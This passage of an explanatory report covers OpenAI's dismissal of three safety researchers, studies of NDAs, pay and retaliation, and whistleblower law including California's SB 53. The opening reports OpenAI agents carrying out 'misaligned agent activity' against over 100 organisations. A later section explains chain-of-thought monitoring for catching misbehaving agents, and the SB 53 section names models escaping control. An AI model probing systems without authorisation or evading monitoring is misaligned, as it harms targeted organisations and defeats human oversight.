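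In the same week as the dismissals, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity". The incidents included a second case of its agents targeting the Australian government. OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' activity and notifying affected organisations for some months. The total may include many cases in which an agent probed a website but never got in.

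Altman has said of OpenAI's disclosures, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." The company has also conceded that it needs clearer standards for when to disclose an incident. A jury found that Uber's chief security officer had deliberately kept a breach from a federal agency. Nobody has proved anything similar about OpenAI, and outsiders might struggle to tell a slow review from a decision to keep quiet.

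### OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that an investigation had confirmed the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

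The dismissals came at an awkward time for OpenAI. On 12 September, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors put the signing two days before the dismissals.

On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The company said the next day that it had fired them after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told NPR that each researcher had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went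 beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

OpenAI gave no examples. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach. Korbak, however, says OpenAI linked his dismissal to METR when it fired him.

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated violations and a loss of trust | Their safety work and their contact with outside groups |
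| The rules | Clear | Still being written during the Hugging Face investigation |
| Confidential information | All three mishandled it | None of them shared it outside the company |
| Outside evaluators | The company still wants them | The company might use the dismissals as an excuse to restrict them |

In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. The researchers had asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, keep its models open to monitoring and let its safety staff talk freely to colleagues elsewhere. The research leader also wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

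Some evidence supports that last claim. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, which the signatories called "pacing", a term Wang had coined. By the researchers' own count, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. OpenAI is not known to have fired anyone for signing. But it could tolerate employees signing a public petition and still punish them for discussing its unreleased work with an outside organisation.

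### What the three researchers say

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He says the company's head of safety told him in a meeting that OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but got no details and nothing in writing.

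In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was making its policies for it "in real time". They say Korbak made every effort to follow the rules as they stood. This is a reasonable defence for someone accused of breaking a rule that did not exist a month earlier. But it also suggests that Korbak sometimes had to judge for himself what he could tell METR, and his managers might in good faith have disagreed afterwards.

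Balesni, a founding member of the outside evaluator Apollo Research, helped investigate the breach. He was also trying to get AI companies to agree to protect chain-of-thought monitoring. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it acts. People or other AI systems can read it for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. If a company changes a model's design in a way that makes this reasoning harder to follow, the company loses one of its main ways to catch a misbehaving agent.

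Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking, and wrote, "I never shared company IP." According to the letter, he discussed the work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

So Balesni did share some materials, and the dispute may be about whether he removed enough from them. Suppose a researcher wants to warn other companies that a certain design change makes models harder to monitor. He deletes the model's name and the numbers but keeps one sentence describing the change. He might consider that sentence the warning itself, while his employer considers it the most valuable secret in the document. Both could be sincere, and an outsider would have to read the sentence to judge who was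 right.

Wang's case seems to have little to do with outside evaluators. She says OpenAI told her it had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but she says the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

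If this is accurate, firing Wang looks harsh, since she reported the mistake herself and the company had failed to fix the cause. OpenAI says all three violated its policies more than once, so it may have had other reasons. OpenAI has the IT requests and the mail server's access records, which could probably settle much of this.

The researchers also deny leaking to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns it raised. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. That is a plausible reason not to leak, but it doesn't prove they didn't. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of the leak. The researchers also say that colleagues have heard rumours about a board-level memo, but that nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them.

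### Personal phones and disappearing messages

OpenAI reportedly fired the researchers after checking their personal phones. Constantin writes that the company found they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

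Disappearing messages have ordinary uses, though they look suspicious. Many people turn them on for privacy, and security researchers often do so by habit. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email. At FTX, however, such messages left investigators with few records of important decisions.

A phone with deleted messages can show that two people talked, but not what they said. If this is OpenAI's only evidence, it cannot prove that anyone leaked a model design, and the researchers cannot produce the messages to prove that they didn't. OpenAI may have other evidence, such as copies of files or messages that survived on someone else's phone.

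OpenAI has also chosen its words carefully. "Mishandled" could mean giving a secret to an outsider, but it could also mean discussing work on a personal phone or deleting messages that a policy required staff to keep. An employee could do either of the last two without any confidential information reaching a competitor, so the researchers' denial and OpenAI's accusation might both be true.

OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks that autumn. The Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. No public evidence connects the three researchers to that case, but the arrest may help explain why the company was unwilling to overlook a breach of its rules.

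The phone inspection probably affected more people than the three researchers. An employee who has talked to a friend at an outside safety organisation now has to consider that OpenAI may ask to see the conversation. That employee would care a lot about whether the researchers freely agreed to hand over their phones, and what would have happened if they had refused.

### Whether the researchers are whistleblowers

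Casar wrote of the firings, "This looks like they're firing whistleblowers." A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, and neither side's account fits that description well. OpenAI says the three researchers were careless or worse with its information, while the researchers say they were doing the work they were hired to do. The term better fits the two employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the breach.

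The law would probably not have protected the three researchers. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside safety organisation and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one, Nolan reports. He said he could not judge whether OpenAI was right to fire the researchers without knowing what they had shared and with whom.

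Bullock's position is more defensible than it may sound. If the law protected any disclosure to a private safety group, an employee could hand over the design of an unreleased model and the company could do nothing. The group might have poor security or employ someone who later joined a rival. A regulator at least has legal duties to protect what it receives.

Koch, Turner and Scorah, who between them have worked inside a frontier AI company and helped AI whistleblowers, argue that when companies police themselves, each one "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". They write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. They think the public has little reason to trust the company's account of the dismissals, since outsiders had to reveal several of its incidents.

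They are right that this gives OpenAI a lot of control. But it is consistent for a company to let METR examine its records under an agreement and to object when an employee sends the same records to an acquaintance over Signal. Their argument is strongest as a criticism of how OpenAI separated permitted conversations from prohibited ones. If Korbak had to talk to METR and the rules were changing meanwhile, the company should have told him which conversations it considered prohibited before firing him over them.

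The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That had not happened by December. OpenAI named METR in November as one of four organisations that would assess its work from inside the company.

### The letter from House Democrats

Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They expressed concern that he had fired "apparent whistleblowers" while OpenAI "continues to experience a slew of cybersecurity incidents". They asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and asked the company to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

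The lawmakers asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They pointed out that OpenAI's reply of 31 August had not mentioned the two employees who reportedly warned executives about monitoring. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI had by then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. They asked it to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place.

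OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer by early December, though it may have replied privately. The lawmakers were in the House minority, and their letter, unlike a subpoena, did not oblige the company to respond.

### Federal, Californian and European inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency from which Uber had withheld information, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of September. In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed them over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. It does not appear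 to have charged OpenAI with anything by early December.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena around 1 October, as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. He does not appear to have announced any result.

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web has reported that some lawyers think the law's research exemption may cover tests like OpenAI's.

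These inquiries might establish when OpenAI learned about the German wiki, because investigators can demand internal messages and incident logs. They are less likely to settle why OpenAI fired three employees, since all three inquiries, as publicly described, concern the safety of AI models and the companies' incidents, not their treatment of staff.

### Who has the evidence

The most important unknown is what information, if any, the researchers shared. Many people would think OpenAI had to act if they shared a detailed description of a new model's design. If they instead explained a log that METR needed to understand the Hugging Face breach, the dismissals would look much more like punishment for cooperating with an investigation. The public also does not know what the relevant policies were at the time, who approved which conversations, or whether any of the information concerned incidents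 that OpenAI had not yet disclosed.

OpenAI has the policies, the email records and the findings of its own investigation. It has some good reasons not to publish them, since describing a leaked secret in detail would spread it further and the three researchers it fired may sue. But neither reason explains why it would withhold a specific written accusation from the researchers, who already know what they shared. Balesni has invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns.

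The researchers cannot easily publish the evidence either. To show that a message contained nothing confidential, they would have to reveal what it said, and if OpenAI disagreed, it could accuse them of another violation. They have denied the accusation in general terms, but both the accusation and the denial are too general for readers to check.

METR and Greenblatt presumably know what the researchers told them. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. It may have agreed to keep OpenAI's information confidential, and its work depends on the company's cooperation.

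Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies responsible for safety at the company. Those bodies could ask for the investigation's findings, read the policies and question both sides. OpenAI would still decide how much of their conclusions to make public, as it did in 2024, when it released only a summary of the WilmerHale review.

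## What studies find about silence agreements, pay and retaliation

Each case so far depended on a few people who spoke up or could have. Researchers have looked for the same pressures across thousands of companies, but they haven't studied frontier AI companies specifically. Most measured behavior similar to whistleblowing about fraud, such as employees posting online reviews or complaining about workplace safety.

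### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what moves people to report wrongdoing. Its aim is to help governments design a reporting office for the AI industry. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

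At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. Employers retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of them, a range that allows for cases where the record was unclear. Between 20 and 30 percent unjustly lost their jobs. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80 percent made their last report outside it. At Theranos, Tyler Shultz similarly reported first to Elizabeth Holmes, then to a state regulator and then to a reporter.

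These figures describe people who reported wrongdoing successfully and became well known for it. An employee whose manager listened and fixed the problem would rarely become famous, so the sample probably exaggerates how often people have to report outside their organization. It also can't show what keeps others silent, because everyone in it reported, even though fear of retaliation had deterred at least 43 percent of them to some extent.

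A researcher who studies only whistleblowers cannot tell whether fear of retaliation has silenced hundreds of other employees or none. Suppose 1,000 employees see wrongdoing, and 800 of them fear retaliation. If 5 percent of the fearful employees and 30 percent of the others speak up, there will be 40 fearful whistleblowers and 60 who were not afraid. The numbers would be the same if only 400 employees were fearful and fear had no effect, so that 10 percent of each group spoke up.

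Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem. They tried to record what whistleblowers' silent colleagues had done, but found too little information to publish. Their study usefully describes what happens to whistleblowers, but it doesn't show what causes people to report or how common reporting is.

### What happened when states weakened NDAs

To study why employees stay silent, researchers need something that changes the pressure on them to keep quiet without changing what they have to report. Laws in three US states came close to providing this. The laws, which took effect in California and New Jersey in 2019 and in Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain unlawful conduct at work.

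*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) examined whether employees wrote more critical reviews on Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers anonymously, after some states limited what non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) could cover. It used more than 3.6 million reviews from 2015 to 2021 and a survey of 33,000 workers that measured how common NDAs were in each industry. About 41 percent of construction workers had signed one, compared with 70 percent in professional and technical services.

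The three states passed other workplace laws at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effects of those laws with those of the NDA laws. The researchers instead measured how much more ratings fell in industries where NDAs were common than in industries where they were rare, then compared that gap in the three states with the gap elsewhere. For example, if California's ratings fell by 0.20 stars in an industry with many NDAs and by 0.10 in one with few, the gap would be 0.10. If the gap in other states was 0.02, the researchers would attribute the remaining 0.08 to the new law.

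In an industry with typical NDA use, the laws lowered the average rating by about 0.16 stars out of five, or 5 percent. Employees wrote 8 percent more about the downsides of their jobs, but no more about the upsides. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22 percent, or about four more reviews in every thousand. Employees who left poor reviews also became less likely to hide their job titles, which suggests they were less afraid of being identified.

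This is fairly strong evidence that the laws caused the change in ratings, because ratings in the industries and states being compared had moved roughly in parallel before the laws. But only three states changed their laws, and they did so during the #MeToo movement. Accounting for news coverage of NDAs reduced the estimated effect by a fifth, so employees may have been responding partly to the publicity.

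The evidence on formal complaints is weaker. Sexual harassment charges filed with the federal employment commission rose by 26 percent, but the increase among women was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A 43 percent rise in safety inspections prompted by complaints was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the pandemic had given workers new reasons to complain.

The team published a revised version in 2026. Its estimates are a 6 percent fall in ratings and a 24 percent rise in mentions of harassment, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). The fall was concentrated among companies that already had low ratings, whereas the 2022 version also found more negative reviews of companies with above-average ratings. The average effect therefore seems more reliable than any claim about which employers had the most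 to hide.

Some of the newly available information reached investors. Holstead and colleagues found that companies affected by such laws received more press coverage than others, especially about legal issues and social responsibility. The articles were more negative, and share prices reacted to them more strongly. The comparison with unaffected companies supports the view that the laws caused these changes. The increase in coverage was concentrated at companies with large workforces and high media visibility, so it may not occur at a small startup that few reporters follow.

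*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that workplace safety improved and companies filled vacancies faster after states passed laws limiting NDAs. But *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, by Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), found that startups covered by the laws hired fewer women and raised less venture capital, though they also promoted more women. The paper attributes the fall in hiring of women to fear of lawsuits.

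A related California law limits secret settlements of harassment and assault claims. The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession at Stanford (2026) reports that the other harms critics had predicted from the law did not appear on the scale they had feared. In particular, lawyers' clients did not seem to be getting smaller settlements.

### Stock options and silence

A stock option lets an employee buy shares later at a price fixed now. An employee with options to buy 1,000 shares at $20 each gains $30,000 if fraud pushes the price up to $50, but nothing if the fraud is exposed and the price falls to $15. Executives who are falsifying accounts might therefore give ordinary staff options so that they have a reason to keep quiet.

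*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined 663 companies that shareholders had sued over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011. While they were allegedly misreporting, these companies granted 14 percent more stock options than companies that nobody had accused, according to *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud* (Morris, 2017). After the misreporting stopped, they cut their grants by 32 percent. Companies that had no whistleblower had granted 78 percent more options than those that an insider reported.

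These findings are all associations. A company that is short of cash might both exaggerate its profits and pay staff in options, with no plan to silence anyone. Grants might fall afterwards because the share price collapsed and employees no longer want them. The 78 percent figure also depends on a small group, since insiders reported only about a tenth of the companies. In a published critique, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and says further research is needed to rule out other explanations.

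In a 2016 Columbia Business School press release, Rajgopal said that even a small increase in stock-based pay can make employees less likely to report wrongdoing, which goes beyond what the data establish. The data may also understate the effect, because companies where stock options kept every employee silent might never have been sued, and so would be missing from the sample.

### The cost of losing a job

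Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in state unemployment benefits to test whether fear of dismissal silences employees. Higher benefits make losing a job less harmful but don't change the hazards in a particular factory. After benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were not all unfounded. The effect was concentrated at companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation was more likely.

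This is good evidence that the cost of retaliation affects reporting. *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a seminar abstract, estimates that a law preventing all job losses among whistleblowers would increase complaints by 36.9 percent. The estimate relies on a lot of extrapolation, because no state had such a law and the study measured only responses to higher benefits.

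Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *The Value of Outside Options Amid the Threat of Retaliation*, studied the opposite change. They reasoned that when jobs are scarce, people with weaker evidence of sexual harassment will keep quiet, so the federal commission will uphold a larger share of the charges it receives. They found that this share rose with unemployment. In an earlier version, they also found that it rose by more than 30 percent after North Carolina halved its unemployment programme. They inferred the silence from the quality of the charges because complaints that were never made can't be counted. Google searches about workplace harassment also rose relative to charges during the recession, which supports their explanation.

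Protecting workers from retaliation can reduce the wrongdoing itself. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that workplace injuries fell substantially in states that stopped employers from firing people for whistleblowing or claiming compensation. Because the rule covered both, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from protecting whistleblowers.

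Rewards seem to work too. Under the False Claims Act, someone who sues over fraud against the US government can receive part of the money it recovers. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that people filed more lawsuits after appeals court decisions made these rewards more attractive. The government also joined a larger percentage of the lawsuits, which suggests that the extra ones were not mostly frivolous.

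### Who finds fraud, and how much nobody finds

Beri and Baker's 90 percent is the share of whistleblowers who were employees, not the share of corporate wrongdoing that employees uncovered. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined reported frauds at large US companies and identified who had brought each one to light. Employees accounted for 19 percent, the largest share. Industry regulators accounted for 16 percent, the media and auditors for 14 percent each, and the SEC for 6 percent.

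These percentages are descriptive, and each discovery is credited to only one party. The Theranos investigation, for example, began with complaints from insiders, but a reporter and federal inspectors did much of the remaining work. The percentages also exclude undetected frauds.

To estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected, Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's accounting firm. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors in 2002 and came under much closer scrutiny than other companies. If both groups had committed fraud at the same rate, any extra fraud exposed among Andersen's former clients would show how much usually stays hidden. For example, if 30 frauds were exposed per 1,000 former clients and 10 per 1,000 other companies, normal scrutiny would be catching at most a third of frauds.

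*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected, and that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The detection estimate is based on the closer scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's former clients received after the auditor collapsed. If that scrutiny missed some frauds, the share that goes undetected is higher than estimated.

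The method gives a causal estimate of what scrutiny reveals, provided that Andersen's clients were not already unusually dishonest. The researchers checked for differences such as industry and region but could not rule out every hidden one. The detection rate also depends on how fraud is defined. It ranged from 29 to 52 percent across four measures, some of which include alleged but unproven misconduct. Theranos and FTX were private companies, so neither would have been in such a sample, and nobody knows whether the same rate applies to companies like them.

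### How far the results apply to frontier AI companies

Staff at frontier AI companies can usually find other work, so losing a job harms them less than it harms most of the people in the studies of unemployment and benefits. This should make them more willing to report wrongdoing. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But a researcher who becomes known for leaking may stop getting such offers, especially in such a tight-knit industry.

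High pay could make employees more or less willing to speak up. An engineer with several years of savings can afford a lawyer and a long job search, which the Shultz family could manage only at great cost. But that engineer also loses more income for each month out of work, and unemployment benefits would replace very little of it.

Valuable equity should reduce reporting for as long as employees cannot sell it. Someone with $2 million in shares loses $200,000 if a report cuts the company's value by a tenth, even if nobody retaliates. OpenAI's threat to cancel vested equity put all of that equity at risk. The study of stock options is consistent with this effect, but its evidence on cause is the weakest among the main studies. Holdings at AI companies can also be far larger than an ordinary employee's options. Staff who have already sold their shares, as Beth Barnes had, are freer to speak.

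Small teams make a source easier to identify, much as need-to-know rules probably did at Theranos. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr found somewhat larger effects at smaller employers, but the difference could have been due to chance. Loyalty also affects whom people report. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Irvine, found that people in close groups were less likely to report wrongdoers inside the group but more likely to report those outside it. A safety researcher might protect a teammate and still report an executive. A small staff can also make wrongdoing easier to notice, because each person may see more of the company's work unless need-to-know rules prevent it.

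AI staff also often worry about risks that may be legal, such as releasing a model after too little testing, whereas a safety inspector can check whether a machine lacks a guard, and the three state laws covered unlawful conduct. The studies offer little guidance on whether weaker NDAs or better job prospects would lead AI staff to speak up about such risks.

Equity that employees cannot yet sell probably does more to keep them silent than the ease of finding another job does to help them speak, because a new employer can replace a salary much more easily than several years of shares. Researchers could test this by measuring how often former OpenAI employees criticised the company before and after May 2024, when it promised not to cancel their equity. They could compare the change with the record of former Anthropic employees, whose equity was never under such a threat, but would have to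 account for OpenAI also giving its former staff more to criticise that year.

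## What the law lets an employee reveal

In the United States, the risk an employee takes by revealing a company secret depends heavily on who receives it. A file that is safe to give to a state official may lead to a lawsuit if the employee gives it to a reporter. The company can also fire the employee, and a law that prevents the lawsuit doesn't necessarily protect the employee's job.

### Giving a trade secret to an official or a lawyer

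When Tyler Shultz wrote to New York's public-health laboratory about Theranos in 2014, he could not be sure that a judge would excuse him for revealing a trade secret to report a crime. *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (Menell, 2017) proposed a clearer rule that would let employees take secrets, under seal, to a trusted intermediary. Congressional staff noticed an early draft of the article, and Congress put the idea into the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016.

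Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, protects some disclosures of trade secrets from liability under federal and state trade-secret law. The person must disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee keeps this immunity even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Someone who sues an employer for retaliation can also use the secret in court if the documents containing it stay sealed.

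The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to reporters or disclosures about dangers that break no law. It applies to trade-secret claims, with no reference to breach of contract, so an employer could still try to sue over the nondisclosure agreement. It doesn't stop the employer from firing the employee. It also doesn't excuse unlawful access to the material, which is a particular risk under need-to-know rules. An engineer who borrows a colleague's password to confirm a suspicion may be liable for opening the file, even if the immunity covers handing it over.

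Employers must mention the immunity, or refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations, in any contract that covers confidential information. A company that does neither can still sue the employee, but cannot collect punitive damages or its legal fees.

A court first granted the immunity in March 2018, almost two years after Congress created it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2018). A dismissed manager had sued her former employer, Lannett, for discrimination, and Lannett countersued, alleging that she had kept trade secrets and disclosed some of them to her lawyer. The court found that she had done this under a court order and that the immunity covered it.

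### The SEC's rule against impeding reports

A broader SEC rule bars anyone from impeding a person from telling the agency's staff about a possible violation of securities law. An agreement that discourages such reports can break the rule even if the company never enforces the agreement.

The SEC brought 17 cases over such agreements between 2015 and April 2023, Fortune reported. In the first, the government contractor KBR paid $130,000 and changed its confidentiality statement to tell employees they did not have to notify the company before reporting to an agency. The video game company Activision Blizzard settled in 2023. Most of its separation agreements expressly allowed reports to the SEC, but they also required former employees to tell the company if an agency asked them for information. The SEC concluded that this requirement undermined that permission.

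The rule also applies to private companies. In September 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, paid $225,000 to settle charges over separation agreements that let former employees file complaints but made them give up any reward for doing so. KBR, Activision and Monolith all settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Being private therefore did not exempt OpenAI from the rule when its employees complained to the SEC about its agreements in 2024.

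The fines are small, and Mary Inman, a lawyer for whistleblowers, told Bloomberg that some companies would "roll the dice" until the fines got bigger. The rule also helps only with securities violations. Releasing an unsafe AI model is not a securities violation, though lying to investors about the model's safety could be.

### Dangerous but legal

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. California's general law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, is one of the stronger ones. It protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke a law and who reports this to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate.

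LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives an example of what section 1102.5 does not cover. A company's tests show that its model can give extremely effective help with a biological weapon to a would-be attacker who makes a little effort to get around its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway. If no law forbids the release, the section does not protect a tester who warns the government.

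Some states have closed this gap for every industry. Illinois protects employees who in good faith report a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, and New York has a similar rule. Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California.

### Who can report what under SB 53

California responded with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but some duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law narrows the gap in two ways.

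California law makes some kinds of secrecy by AI developers illegal. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer must also publish its safety rules and follow them. Because violating any of these duties is now illegal, section 1102.5 protects every employee in California who reports a suspected violation.

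The second is to protect some employees who report a danger even when the company has broken no law. It protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

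The danger has to be very large. It must come from a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight;
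- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

If a tester finds that a model gives excellent instructions for bombing a stadium with ordinary explosives, this part of SB 53 does not apply, even though hundreds of people could die, because it does not cover that kind of weapon. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this part also excludes a cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out, however large. Even when the kind of danger is covered, neither a safety researcher nor anyone else can easily say whether a new model's flaw might hurt 40 people or 60.

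It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. Earlier drafts covered more people. One protected any employee, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, and another included contractors and unpaid advisers. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The final law leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

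Employees who sue over retaliation need to show only that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can temporarily block the punishment while the case continues, and can make a losing company pay the employee's lawyers. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, so these remedies matter more than the fine.

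### What a developer may leave out of its published documents

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, so they cannot withhold information merely because it is embarrassing.

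A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. A reader might learn that a company removed two paragraphs about a security weakness, but not what the weakness was. The developer must also keep the full text for five years.

The law does not require anyone outside the company to check a redaction before publication, so an employee who has read the full text may be the only person able to object. If the redacted paragraphs describe a failed safety test and contain nothing a rival could use, that employee could reasonably suspect a violation and report it to the attorney general. Investigators should still be able to find the original because of the five-year rule.

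### New York, the European Union and Britain

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large AI developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, so staff must rely on New York's general labour law. That law covers both employees and contractors, and they can report a danger to public health or safety without identifying a broken law or predicting 50 casualties. In most cases, though, they must try to tell their employer before going to a public body.

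In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors and shareholders as well as employees, and LawAI notes that it also protects family members, who in San Francisco often work in the same industry. Someone who follows its rules is not liable for revealing a trade secret. Unlike California law and the federal immunity, the directive also protects some people who go to the press. They generally have to report to the authorities first and wait about three months for action, but can skip this if the public faces an imminent danger or if the authorities are likely to conceal the evidence. Like California's general law, the directive mainly concerns breaches of the law. Its reach also depends on each member state's legislation, and it may not apply to an employee in California.

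Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, which covers Google DeepMind's staff in London, protects workers who reasonably believe that they are acting in the public interest and that their information tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing. These include a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, and an attempt to conceal any of them. A danger can qualify even if it is legal. No contract can take this protection away, even one that bans criticism of the employer for life.

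The conditions for telling a reporter are stricter. A worker must not be acting for personal gain, and must usually have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Moral objections to a lawful military contract, like those that led Sofia Liguori to resign, would be much harder to bring under the Act's protection than a warning about a dangerous model.

### The federal bill and the threat to state laws

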